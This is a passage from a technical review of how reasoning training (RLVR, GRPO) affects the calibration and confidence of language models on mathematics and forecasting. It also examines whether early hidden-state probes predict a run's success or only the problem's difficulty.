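| Agreement among ten complete answers | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 | 0.242 | 0.135 | 0.082 |

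Token probability does have the fault Welch and colleagues suspect. In the version of the model trained to reason, it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones no better than chance. That model's answers were 80.3% correct. If its calibration error of 0.189 is all overconfidence, its average probability was about 0.99, so it gave high probabilities to nearly all its answers, right or wrong.

Agreement between complete, separate runs on the same problem moved in the opposite direction, becoming much more reliable with reasoning. A model that reasons its way to a mistake in one run often reaches a different answer in another. The idea that confidence builds up whether or not the answer is right therefore fits the token probability of an answer given after the reasoning, but not the agreement between runs.

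To test their explanation, Welch and colleagues hid every mention of the final answer in the traces and measured the answer's probability again. On MathVista, this raised the PRR from 0.115 to 0.200 among traces that mentioned the answer. Hiding the same number of random tokens instead lowered it to −0.032. The PRR without reasoning was 0.522 on these problems, so explicit mentions account for only a small part of the drop. On OK-VQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about images, hiding the answer raised the PRR much more, from 0.141 to 0.475.

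### The Martingale Score

The martingale property can also serve as a test. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for cases in which a model's present belief predicts how the belief will change. For each reasoning step, they take the belief before it, $b_{\text{prior}}$, and the change that follows, $\Delta b$, and fit a straight line over many questions:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

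The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score, and for a rational reasoner it should be zero. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise compared with low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. If the score is 0.1 and a model's belief is 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another, the gap between them will grow by 0.05 on average in the next step. A negative score means the gaps tend to shrink.

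Unlike the curves on MathVista, this test tracks a claim that the researcher chose in advance, such as whether a certain event will happen. It also requires no correct answers. This is useful because a model's ability to solve the task can obscure whether its beliefs are consistent, as Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*.

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on three kinds of non-mathematical task. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, judged opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported the claim at each step, so the measured beliefs are what a reader would infer from the text.

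With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are for a single step, so the effect can add up over a long trace. Asking the model to think critically made little difference. The average score over all tasks was 0.072 with that prompt, 0.075 with no special prompt, and 0.082 when the prompt told the model to stick to its first view. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

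A positive score shows that the beliefs violate the martingale property, but not which belief is wrong. Suppose GPT-4o rates a model's belief at 0.6 early on and at 0.8 later, and the claims rated this way are true 80% of the time. The later belief was right and the early one was too cautious. This could easily happen if a model leans strongly towards an answer from the start but takes a few paragraphs to say so. The score also can't show whether an initial leaning affects the reasoning the model writes or the answer it draws from that reasoning, a distinction Wan, Jia and Li (2025) make in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

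To find out whether entrenchment does harm, He and colleagues compared the score with the accuracy of the forecasts. Combinations that scored near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, the result of always forecasting 50%. Those that scored around 0.04 had Brier scores worse than 0.25. This suggests the later beliefs were too extreme, but it is a correlation across models and prompts, and some prompts were designed to make the model stubborn. The researchers say they did not establish a link with accuracy for the paper decisions.

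DeepSeek-R1 was the only model in the study trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Its scores were positive on all three tasks, but on the opinion questions they were about half the average. He and colleagues say they have not studied such models systematically.

To apply this test to mathematics, a researcher would have to choose each claim before the model continues. In the divisibility example, the researcher could record the model's confidence that the answer is 300 when it first writes that number, and keep measuring confidence in 300 after the model moves on to 400. If the model were rational, its confidence in claims chosen this way would fall as much as it rose over many problems. A predictable rise would be a fault in the model, because the researcher would not have chosen the claims with hindsight.

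## The view that training on correct-or-incorrect rewards drives confidence to the extremes

On this view, overconfidence comes from the training itself, because RLVR penalises a confident mistake no more than a hesitant one. The short version, that training drives confidence towards 0 or 1, runs together three quantities:

- the success rate, which is the share of runs on a given problem that end with the right answer
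- the probability of the favoured answer, which is the share of runs that end with the model's most common answer, right or wrong
- stated confidence

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to the divisibility problem, 400, in 70% of runs and a wrong answer, 300, in 20%. Its success rate and the probability of its most common answer are both 70%. If it instead gives 300 in 70% of runs and 400 in 20%, its most common answer still has a probability of 70%, but its success rate is only 20%. Training that raises the probability of the most common answer to 95% would raise the success rate to 95% in the first case and lower it to 5% or less in the second.

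In experiments, success rates have moved towards 0% or 100% during training, rising on most problems and falling sharply on a few. The probability of the favoured answer has moved towards 1. Stated confidence on mathematics has also risen, but it was already near the top of the scale before training.

### Early findings on post-training

Before RLVR became common, researchers suspected that later stages of training might damage calibration. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) cited 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues as evidence that language models can be well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage, in which they learn to predict text. Zhu, Xu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on example requests and responses, made LLaMA-7B's calibration worse, and that reinforcement learning from human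 feedback (RLHF) then left it about the same.

Their measure was the probability of a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Damani and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 for the claim that reinforcement learning often erodes calibration. They also cite a 2023 finding that models trained with RLHF state confidences that are better calibrated than their probabilities, so the choice of measure already mattered then. RLHF rewards responses that people prefer, so none of this evidence directly tests the effect of rewarding correct answers.

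### How GRPO treats a group of runs

GRPO calculates each run's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the run's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight runs are correct, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each correct run has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong run has (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73. The next table gives the advantages for groups of eight with other numbers of correct runs.

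| Correct runs out of 8 | Advantage of a correct run | Advantage of a wrong run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage, so a lone correct run has a strong effect. But hard problems often produce no correct run at all. At a success rate of 5%, the chance that all eight runs fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%. Such a group teaches the model nothing. (Gai and colleagues' account of premature confidence on hard problems starts from a similar shortage of good reasoning to reinforce.)

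Correct runs never have a negative advantage and wrong runs never have a positive one, so the reward on a problem pushes only towards a higher success rate on that problem, never towards 0. If the success rate falls, the cause must be indirect. For example, updates on other problems may change the same parameters, or a penalty on one wrong answer may shift probability to a different wrong answer.

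*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) analyses this second effect at the level of single tokens. When training penalises a token, the probability it loses goes disproportionately to tokens that were already likely. Rewarding correct runs widens the top-ranked token's lead over its alternatives, so both kinds of update tend to concentrate probability.

### Sharpening, right and wrong

Sharpening shifts a model's probability onto fewer answers, whether or not they are right. Its effect on calibration depends on whether the answer it favours is right. For example, a model might face two problems with two possible answers each, and give one answer in 60% of its runs on each problem. This majority answer is right on problem A and wrong on problem B. Sharpening raises its share to 95% on both. The last column of the table treats agreement, the share of runs that give the majority answer, as the confidence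 in that answer and gives the squared error, as in the Brier score.

| Problem | Majority answer | Agreement | Success rate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | right | 60% | 60% | 0.16 |
| A, after | right | 95% | 95% | 0.0025 |
| B, before | wrong | 60% | 40% | 0.36 |
| B, after | wrong | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |

With nine problems like A for every one like B, the average success rate rises from 58% to 86% and the Brier score improves from 0.18 to 0.09. The model becomes more accurate and better calibrated without changing its preferred answer to any problem. With equal numbers of A and B, the average success rate stays at 50% and the Brier score worsens from 0.26 to 0.45. The Brier score would stay the same if the preferred answer were right on 77.5% of problems, which is halfway between the old and new confidence levels.

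If problem B were in the training set, GRPO would often reward the minority answer, since 40% of runs are correct. Confident error is more likely on training problems where correct answers are very rare, and on new problems, where no reward corrects the majority answer and the model has learned to concentrate on its most common answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly concludes from training experiments that sharpening is safest when the correct answer already appears often enough in the samples, and that performance is fragile on problems the model solves only occasionally.

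### Success rates on individual problems

The clearest example of success rates moving to both extremes comes from a very small model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks its success rates on its GSM8K training problems over 50 passes through the data. With GRPO, more and more problems had success rates near 0 or 1. The same happened with RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each run with the average of the others but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division can't be the only cause.

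*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) infers a similar split from pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. In earlier work, RLVR often raised pass@k for small k and lowered it for large k. One would expect this if training moved the model's chance of success close to 1 on some problems and close to 0 on others.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested this on models that produce long traces. Two of them, DeepScaleR and ProRL, have 1.5 billion parameters and were made by further reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Two others came from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The main test used 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. Yang ran each model 128 times on each problem, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per run.

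Before this further training, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved two of the AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 runs each. ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 runs and the other in none. The difference was not luck, because it appeared in both halves of the sample (53 and 52 correct runs out of 64 on the first problem).

RLVR raised the average success rate on hard problems, so it does not simply improve results on easy problems and worsen them on hard ones. The losses came from 2–3% of the problems that the base model had been able to solve. On these, more than 99% of runs after training finished normally with an answer, but they converged on the same wrong one, often the base model's most common answer. Giving the trained model up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution from the base model did not restore success on most of these problems.

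Yang concludes that no single curve relates a problem's success rate before training to its success rate afterwards. That does not rule out sharpening of answers, because wrong answers can be distributed differently on two problems with the same 11% success rate. On an AIME problem with scattered wrong answers, 11% might be enough to make the correct answer the most common one. On another, half of the runs might give the same wrong answer. Sharpening would then raise the success rate on the first problem and lower it on the second.

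These few collapsed problems can matter when a model gets many attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If its success rate is 0.01%, the chance is only 2.5%. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model at between about 10 and 60 attempts. Neither 7-billion-parameter model showed a statistically supported loss.

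Yang also found that token limits can distort such comparisons. On a different set of 1,000 problems, an 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's runs but only 12.2% of DeepScaleR's. Unfinished runs count as wrong, so some of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from finishing within the limit more often.

Success rates alone don't show whether a model's confidence is accurate. But agreement between runs works worst as a measure of confidence when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, because nearly all the runs match.

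### Ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-8B

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode with GRPO on mathematics problems, capping responses at 3,000 tokens, and directly measured its confidence on AIME 2024. They report that mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Positive calibration error (PCE), a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

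The passage with these figures doesn't specify the measure of confidence. The two PCE values match the paper's averages for token probability over five tests. For AIME 2024 alone, the values are 0.431 and 0.505. The next table gives the results for both measures. Two of the printed averages for token probability, 0.248 for ECE after training and 0.796 for AUROC before training, do not match the individual results, so the table gives recalculated values.

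| Test | Measure of confidence | Accuracy: before | after | ECE: before | after | PCE: before | after | AUROC: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | token probability | 27.5% | 42.5% | 0.461 | 0.370 | 0.431 | 0.505 | 0.750 | 0.736 |
| AIME 2024 | stated | 25.8% | 40.0% | 0.534 | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.510 | 0.674 | 0.556 |
| Average of five | token probability | 49.0% | 60.4% | 0.311 | 0.263 | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.776 | 0.749 |
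| Average of five | stated | 46.4% | 57.4% | 0.435 | 0.372 | 0.426 | 0.363 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

ECE fell in every row, and PCE also fell for stated confidence. PCE got worse only for token probabilities, and those figures are puzzling because the paper's formula for PCE leaves out some of the terms in ECE, so PCE can never be larger. Yet on AIME 2024 after training, PCE is 0.505 and ECE is 0.370. Ma and colleagues may have averaged over only the answers in overconfident bins instead of over all answers. In that case, PCE could rise even while total overconfidence fell.

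The rise in mean confidence to 0.98 doesn't fit the table either, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. A model with an accuracy of 42.5% and a mean confidence of 0.98 would have an ECE of at least 0.555, far above 0.370. The confidence curve may come from other responses, such as those sampled during training, or from a different way of combining token probabilities.

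Consistent with the table, GRPO lowered ECE in nine of ten comparisons for two more models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, although the paper does not specify the measure of confidence for these results. The evidence that GRPO makes calibration worse is therefore weaker than the paper suggests. However, AUROC fell in all four rows of the table, and it fell much more for stated confidence than for token probability.

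### Whether the reward forces a single solution

Ma and colleagues also argue that overconfidence is a structural consequence of this kind of reward. For a given problem, the average reward is the total probability of all correct trajectories (complete responses):

$$J = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^+} p(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the model writes response $y$, and $\mathcal{Y}^+$ is the set of correct responses. According to the paper's Proposition 4.1, without a term that encourages variety, any policy that maximises $J$ puts all its probability on a single correct response.

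A policy can reach the maximum reward without collapsing onto a single response. In the divisibility problem, a model could always subtract and correct for double counting, always count last digits, or use each method half the time. If the answer is always 400, all three policies have $J = 1$. The proof relies on a linear function over such a set reaching its maximum at a corner, which here means a single response, but the function can also reach that maximum everywhere between two corners. According to the paper's appendix, any mixture of correct responses earns full reward, but the conclusion there is limited to solutions at a corner. So the proposition as stated is false, and the proof does not show that the reward forces a collapse.

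Even if a model always gave the same correct response to a problem, it would not be overconfident on that problem. Ma and colleagues add that the model would remain nearly deterministic on similar problems, where its answer could be wrong. This is plausible, but they don't specify how similar the problems must be or how often the answer would be wrong. A model that had kept both methods might also be better calibrated on new problems, because its runs would disagree when one method failed.

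Training could still make the model collapse onto one correct method, even though the reward does not require it. In the simplest model of training, each solution has one adjustable score, and each update changes that score in proportion to the solution's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose the model subtracts correctly in 50% of runs, counts last digits correctly in 30%, and is wrong in 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so either correct method earns 0.2 more than average. The score for subtraction rises in proportion to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the score for counting last digits rises in proportion to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

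The more common method gains on the other only because the model tries it more often, and it stops gaining once the model makes no more errors. *Beyond the Sampled Token* describes the same tendency for tokens. This tendency supports the view better than the proposition does, but it would reduce variety gradually, by an amount that depends on how long training continues and where it started.

### Better ECE with worse ranking

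Damani and colleagues found the same combination of lower ECE and lower AUROC on mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on 15,000 mathematics problems from Big-Math and measured its stated confidence. They averaged the mathematics results over MATH-500, GSM8K and new problems from Big-Math. They averaged the out-of-domain results over five question sets unlike the training data, which covered trivia, common sense, science and combining information from several passages.

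| Questions | Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | before training | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Mathematics | after RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Out of domain | before training | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Out of domain | after RLVR | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

ECE on mathematics improved because accuracy rose more than confidence, which was already very high and had little room to rise. If nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, the average stated confidence was about 95% before training (56% accuracy plus 39 points of error) and 99% afterwards (73% plus 26). On that estimate, accuracy rose by 17 points and confidence by only about 4, so the gap between them shrank by 13.

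AUROC depends only on ranking, so this gain does not improve it. When a model gives almost every answer a confidence of about 99%, most comparisons are ties or near-ties, and AUROC is close to 0.5. The value of 0.47, slightly below chance, probably reflects the lack of a useful ranking rather than a real tendency to give wrong answers higher confidence. The lowest figure was 0.45 on MATH-500, with a margin of error of 0.04.

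A low ECE can mean little here, as the results on individual tests show. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 90.6% and ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.05. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 46.8% to only 59.2%, and ECE fell only from 0.49 to 0.43. The model was nearly always confident on both tests, and its ECE was low on GSM8K because that test was easy enough for most of its answers to be correct.

The RLVR model's solutions still contained evidence of whether they were correct. Damani and colleagues trained a separate language model to judge these solutions, and it had an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics. The RLVR model's own stated confidence did not reflect this evidence, perhaps because the model never had to state a confidence during training and its reward would not have depended on one.

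Out of domain, accuracy rose by almost 5 points but ECE still got worse, so confidence must have risen more than accuracy did. This is the study's best evidence that RLVR itself causes overconfidence, but it depends on how the researchers asked each model for its confidence. They prompted the base model to analyse its confidence before stating a number. For the RLVR model, they appended the start of a sentence about its confidence and let the model fill in the number.

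A related experiment suggests that this difference matters. Damani and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on HotpotQA instead of mathematics, and its out-of-domain ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. When they prompted the trained model to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE fell to 0.39, slightly below its value before RLVR. They do not report the same test for the model trained on mathematics. Even without the extra prompt, out-of-domain ECE rose only from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B and stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, both of which were also trained on HotpotQA.

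### Forecasts of random outcomes

In one setting, researchers have shown stated probabilities moving to both extremes and identified the cause. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to forecast yes-or-no outcomes that are partly random. The model states a probability $\hat p$, and its reward is $\log \hat p$ if the event happens and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it doesn't. As with the Brier score, the model maximizes its average reward by stating the true probability.

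In their simulation, GRPO drove the stated probability to the minimum of 0.01 whenever the true probability was below 0.5, and to the maximum of 0.99 whenever it was above. ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed the division by the standard deviation. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.292 with ordinary GRPO and 0.036 without the division. RLOO and PPO, another common algorithm, also produced well-calibrated probabilities in both experiments.

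A small example shows how the division can do this. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, and half the runs in a group give 0.8 while the other half give 0.9. If the event happens, the runs that gave 0.9 receive a reward 0.06 above the group's mean. If it doesn't happen, their reward is 0.35 below the mean. On average they do worse (0.8 × 0.06 − 0.2 × 0.35 = −0.02), so training favours 0.8, as it should.

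After division by the standard deviation, the advantage of the runs that said 0.9 is +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't. Their average advantage is now 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so training favours 0.9. The division removes information about how much each mistake lowered the reward, so all that matters is how often each answer earns the higher reward.

This division doesn't always push confidence to the extremes. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting models, shows that it can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes, depending on how much the rewards vary under each outcome.

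These results don't apply directly to mathematics. A probability of 0.01 that a gene matters is 99% confidence that it doesn't, so even in these experiments confidence in the favoured outcome only goes up. More importantly, the reward in these experiments depends on the stated probability, whereas in ordinary RLVR it doesn't. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) cites Bereket and Leskovec among its evidence that models trained with RLVR are systematically overconfident, which is a broader claim than their finding supports. Damani and colleagues left out the division in their version of GRPO, and their RLVR model still stated nearly uniform confidence.

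### A large model whose calibration improved

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared models' stated confidence on hard factual questions. These are very different from mathematics problems, but the study includes a much larger reasoning model. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated accuracy and ECE only on questions that all the models of a given size had attempted.

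| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| RL-Reasoning-14B | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, was much better calibrated than the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3. Its calibration error was 18 points lower, and higher accuracy accounts for only 7 of those points. If most of the error was overconfidence, R1's average stated confidence was about 66%, compared with 77% for V3, so reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't always make a model more confident.

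Among the Qwen models, calibration was worst in the R1-Distill versions, which had only been trained to imitate reasoning traces, and slightly better in the versions trained with reinforcement learning. By contrast, Yoon and colleagues found that on TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was much better calibrated than Qwen2.5-Instruct. The TriviaQA questions were far easier (about 72% of answers were correct, compared with 17%), and a model that is usually confident looks much better calibrated on questions it can answer.

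R1 also refused only 81 questions, compared with 480 for V3. A user who relied on V3's refusals as a sign of doubt would lose most of that signal with R1, and the ECE on shared questions does not measure this loss. Unlike V3, R1 writes a long trace before it answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the extra reasoning.

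## Do early signals track the solution or only the difficulty of the problem?

Some researchers report that they can predict whether a run will succeed before the model has written any answer, in one case from the first four tokens of the trace. (Zhang and colleagues' probes have an easier task, since they score an intermediate answer that already exists.) The result would be remarkable if the prediction reflected how the solution was going, but much less so if it reflected only the problem's difficulty, which a model can detect from the question alone.

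### How difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC

Suppose a model solves half the problems in a test 90% of the time (the easy ones) and the other half 10% of the time (the hard ones). A signal scores every run on an easy problem high and every run on a hard problem low, whatever happens in the run. In 100 runs on easy problems and 100 on hard ones, 90 of the 100 right answers come from easy problems, and 90 of the 100 wrong answers come from hard ones. AUROC compares the scores of a random right run and a random wrong run. Each run can come from an easy or a hard problem, so there are four cases.

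| Right run is from | Wrong run is from | Chance | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy problem | hard problem | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | right run |
| easy problem | easy problem | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | tie |
| hard problem | hard problem | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | tie |
| hard problem | easy problem | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | wrong run |

Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + ½(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.90. Among runs on the same problem, though, all the scores are equal, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

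Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts this as a formula:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both runs are on the same problem. With one run per problem, $\lambda$ is 0, so the pooled figure contains no information about how runs on the same problem differ. Adding runs raises $\lambda$ only slightly. In the example, 100 problems with ten runs each would give 500 right runs and 500 wrong ones, or 250,000 pairs, of which only 900 share a problem.

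The effect is just as large in real data. Bulut predicted success in 192,000 public DeepSeek-R1 runs from a measure of problem difficulty that did not use the trace. The AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for published hidden-state probes.

### Four tokens into the trace

The four-token result comes from David's *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, which used 1,500 problems from MATH, half easy (levels 1 and 2 out of 5) and half hard (levels 4 and 5). Two models attempted each problem once: Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. At ten points between 4 and 512 tokens, David used a linear probe to predict from the last-layer states of the latest four tokens whether the final answer would be right. The probe's AUROC after four tokens averaged 0.84.

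David also compared different cuts on the same set of problems. Otherwise, easy problems drop out as the cut moves later, because their traces are short. Of the 1,500 traces, only 566 were left at 512 tokens, mostly on hard problems. With a fixed set, a change in AUROC between cuts can't come from a change in the problems. But the set still mixes easy and hard problems, so the probe can score well at every cut by telling them apart.

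The study has no question-only baseline, and it ran each problem only once, so it could not compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The easy and hard groups give some idea of how well such a baseline might have done. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so about 73% of its right answers were on easy problems and 82% of its wrong answers were on hard ones. A score based only on a problem's group would have an AUROC equal to the average of those two shares, or 0.77, which is most of the way from 0.5 to the probe's 0.84. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, but each group still covers two difficulty levels and many topics.

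David's models always chose the most likely next token, so the question determined everything they wrote and every hidden state along the way. After four tokens, the probe could only be detecting how the model had processed the question. Sampling tokens at random doesn't help much this early, because two runs on the same problem have identical hidden states until their texts diverge.

Another possible explanation is that the probe has partly learned which problems have short solutions. The limit of 512 tokens is very short for a reasoning model, and a run that reaches it before giving an answer presumably counts as wrong. The probe can't use prefix length, since all the prefixes at a given cut are equally long, but it may still detect signs that the full solution will be short. David's comparison with next-token entropy and prefix length, which reached only 0.59 after eight tokens, doesn't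 test this possibility.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar early signal. Its hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.787 from the first reasoning step of Qwen2.5-3B on 89 examples, and 0.686 for a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. The paper compares the probe with a classifier that uses only the words of that step. This comparison tests whether the hidden state contains more information than the text, but any extra information could still be about the difficulty of the question.

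Bulut reconstructed David's probe on public data with several runs per problem. After four tokens, the pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the original. Among runs on the same problem, the AUROC was 0.496 after four tokens and no better than chance at any of the ten cuts. Chance performance after four tokens is nearly inevitable, for the reason just given, so the results at later cuts are more informative.

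### The same probes, scored within a problem

He, Xiong and colleagues ran the same check on more models in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026). They sampled 32 runs per question and trained linear probes on hidden states from the ends of reasoning steps. They scored each probe on pairs of runs from any questions, then only on pairs from the same question. The table gives the AUROCs on mathematics.

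| Model | GSM8K: across questions | within | MATH-500: across questions | within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

On MATH-500, the probe has almost no predictive power within a question. The one clear exception to this pattern is R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K, where the probe did about as well within questions as across them. It was the only one of the four models trained specifically on long reasoning traces, although Qwen3-4B has an optional thinking mode. But the exception disappears on MATH-500, so it would be rash to read much into it.

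A low score within questions doesn't prove that the hidden states contain no information about the run. Difficulty is the easiest thing for a probe to learn when its training data mix many questions, and a probe that has learned it may have missed a fainter signal. He, Xiong and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of probe on pairs of runs, one right ($h^+$) and one wrong ($h^-$), from the same question and the same relative stage of the trace. The loss for each pair is

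$$-\log \sigma\bigl(s(h^+) - s(h^-)\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the probe's score and $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a range from 0 to 1. Anything that adds equally to both scores, such as a contribution from the question's difficulty, cancels out. These probes ranked runs on the same question better than the ordinary ones did, and pushing hidden states along the directions they found changed some outcomes. However, the relative stage of a state depends on how long the trace turns out to be, and the later stages come just before the answer, so this is not yet evidence of an early forecast.

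Other attempts to find a signal that distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same problem have had mixed results. Bulut also trained a probe to do this and found only a small average effect, which came mainly from three problems that the model rarely failed. On logic questions, Kirin found that a looped model's early hidden states added little information beyond question difficulty for comparing answers across questions, but helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

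Bulut also tested whether early signals improve on a forecast from the question alone. The test used 89 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty and two small models in thinking mode, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, with up to 16,384 tokens per run. The baseline forecast used the problem's level and topic, simple counts from its text, and which model was attempting it. Bulut fixed the analysis in advance, then added 15 features from the first 512 tokens, including entropy and the geometry of the hidden states. AUROC on the held-out problems rose from 0.83 to 0.85. Because there were only 17 held-out problems, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.05 to +0.17, so a useful improvement remains possible.

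### Signals from the shape of the trace

Another group of studies looks at how a quantity changes over the whole trace instead of at a single point. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, did this for hidden states in three long-reasoning models with 14 billion parameters: R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and Qwen3-14B. They divided each trace into $N$ segments of 500 tokens and averaged the hidden states in each. If $u$ is the vector from the first segment's average to the last one's, and $v_n$ is the change from segment $n-1$ to segment $n$, their three signals for one layer are

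$$\text{Net} = \frac{\|u\|}{N}, \qquad \text{Cumulative} = \sum_{n=2}^{N}\|v_n\|, \qquad \text{Aligned} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\cos(v_n, u)$$

Right answers tended to have higher Net and Aligned Change and lower Cumulative Change. On AIME 2025 the AUROCs were between 0.70 and 0.76 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and between 0.91 and 0.95 for Qwen3-14B. (Some of the detailed figures for Phi-4 duplicate those for R1-Distill, apparently a copying error.)

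Vilas and colleagues sampled five runs per problem but pooled the runs from all problems to calculate AUROC. With 30 problems, at most about 3% of the pairs of right and wrong runs come from the same problem, so even an AUROC of 0.95 could come entirely from differences in difficulty between problems.

Trace length could also explain the pattern. If a trace doubles in length while its start, its end and the typical size of its steps stay the same, Net Change halves, Cumulative Change doubles and Aligned Change roughly halves. Vilas and colleagues divide Net Change by $N$ to control for length, but that works only if the distance from start to end grows in proportion to length. Otherwise, dividing by $N$ makes the signal depend on length. Wrong runs are often much longer than correct ones, as they were for Qwen3-4B in Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, so signals like these would predict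 success even if they reflected only length.

They do test length in one way, by choosing the shortest of the five runs on each problem. This was 1.4 points less accurate on average than a majority vote. But this test compares runs on the same problem, whereas their AUROCs mostly compare runs on different problems, where length is a good guide to difficulty.

Their best evidence comes from another experiment, in which a classifier chose one of the five runs after 2,000 tokens, using the Net and Cumulative Change so far. The model then finished only that run. All five runs were on the same problem and were equally long at that point, so neither the problem nor the length could help the classifier choose. The chosen run was right on 19 of the 30 AIME problems for R1-Distill, against 17 for a majority vote of five complete runs. The figures were 25 and 24 for Phi-4, and 22 and 21 for Qwen3-14B.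 Beating a majority vote with one run suggests that the early states contain some information about the run itself. But the margins are only one or two problems, and comparing the chosen run with a random one would have been a more direct test.

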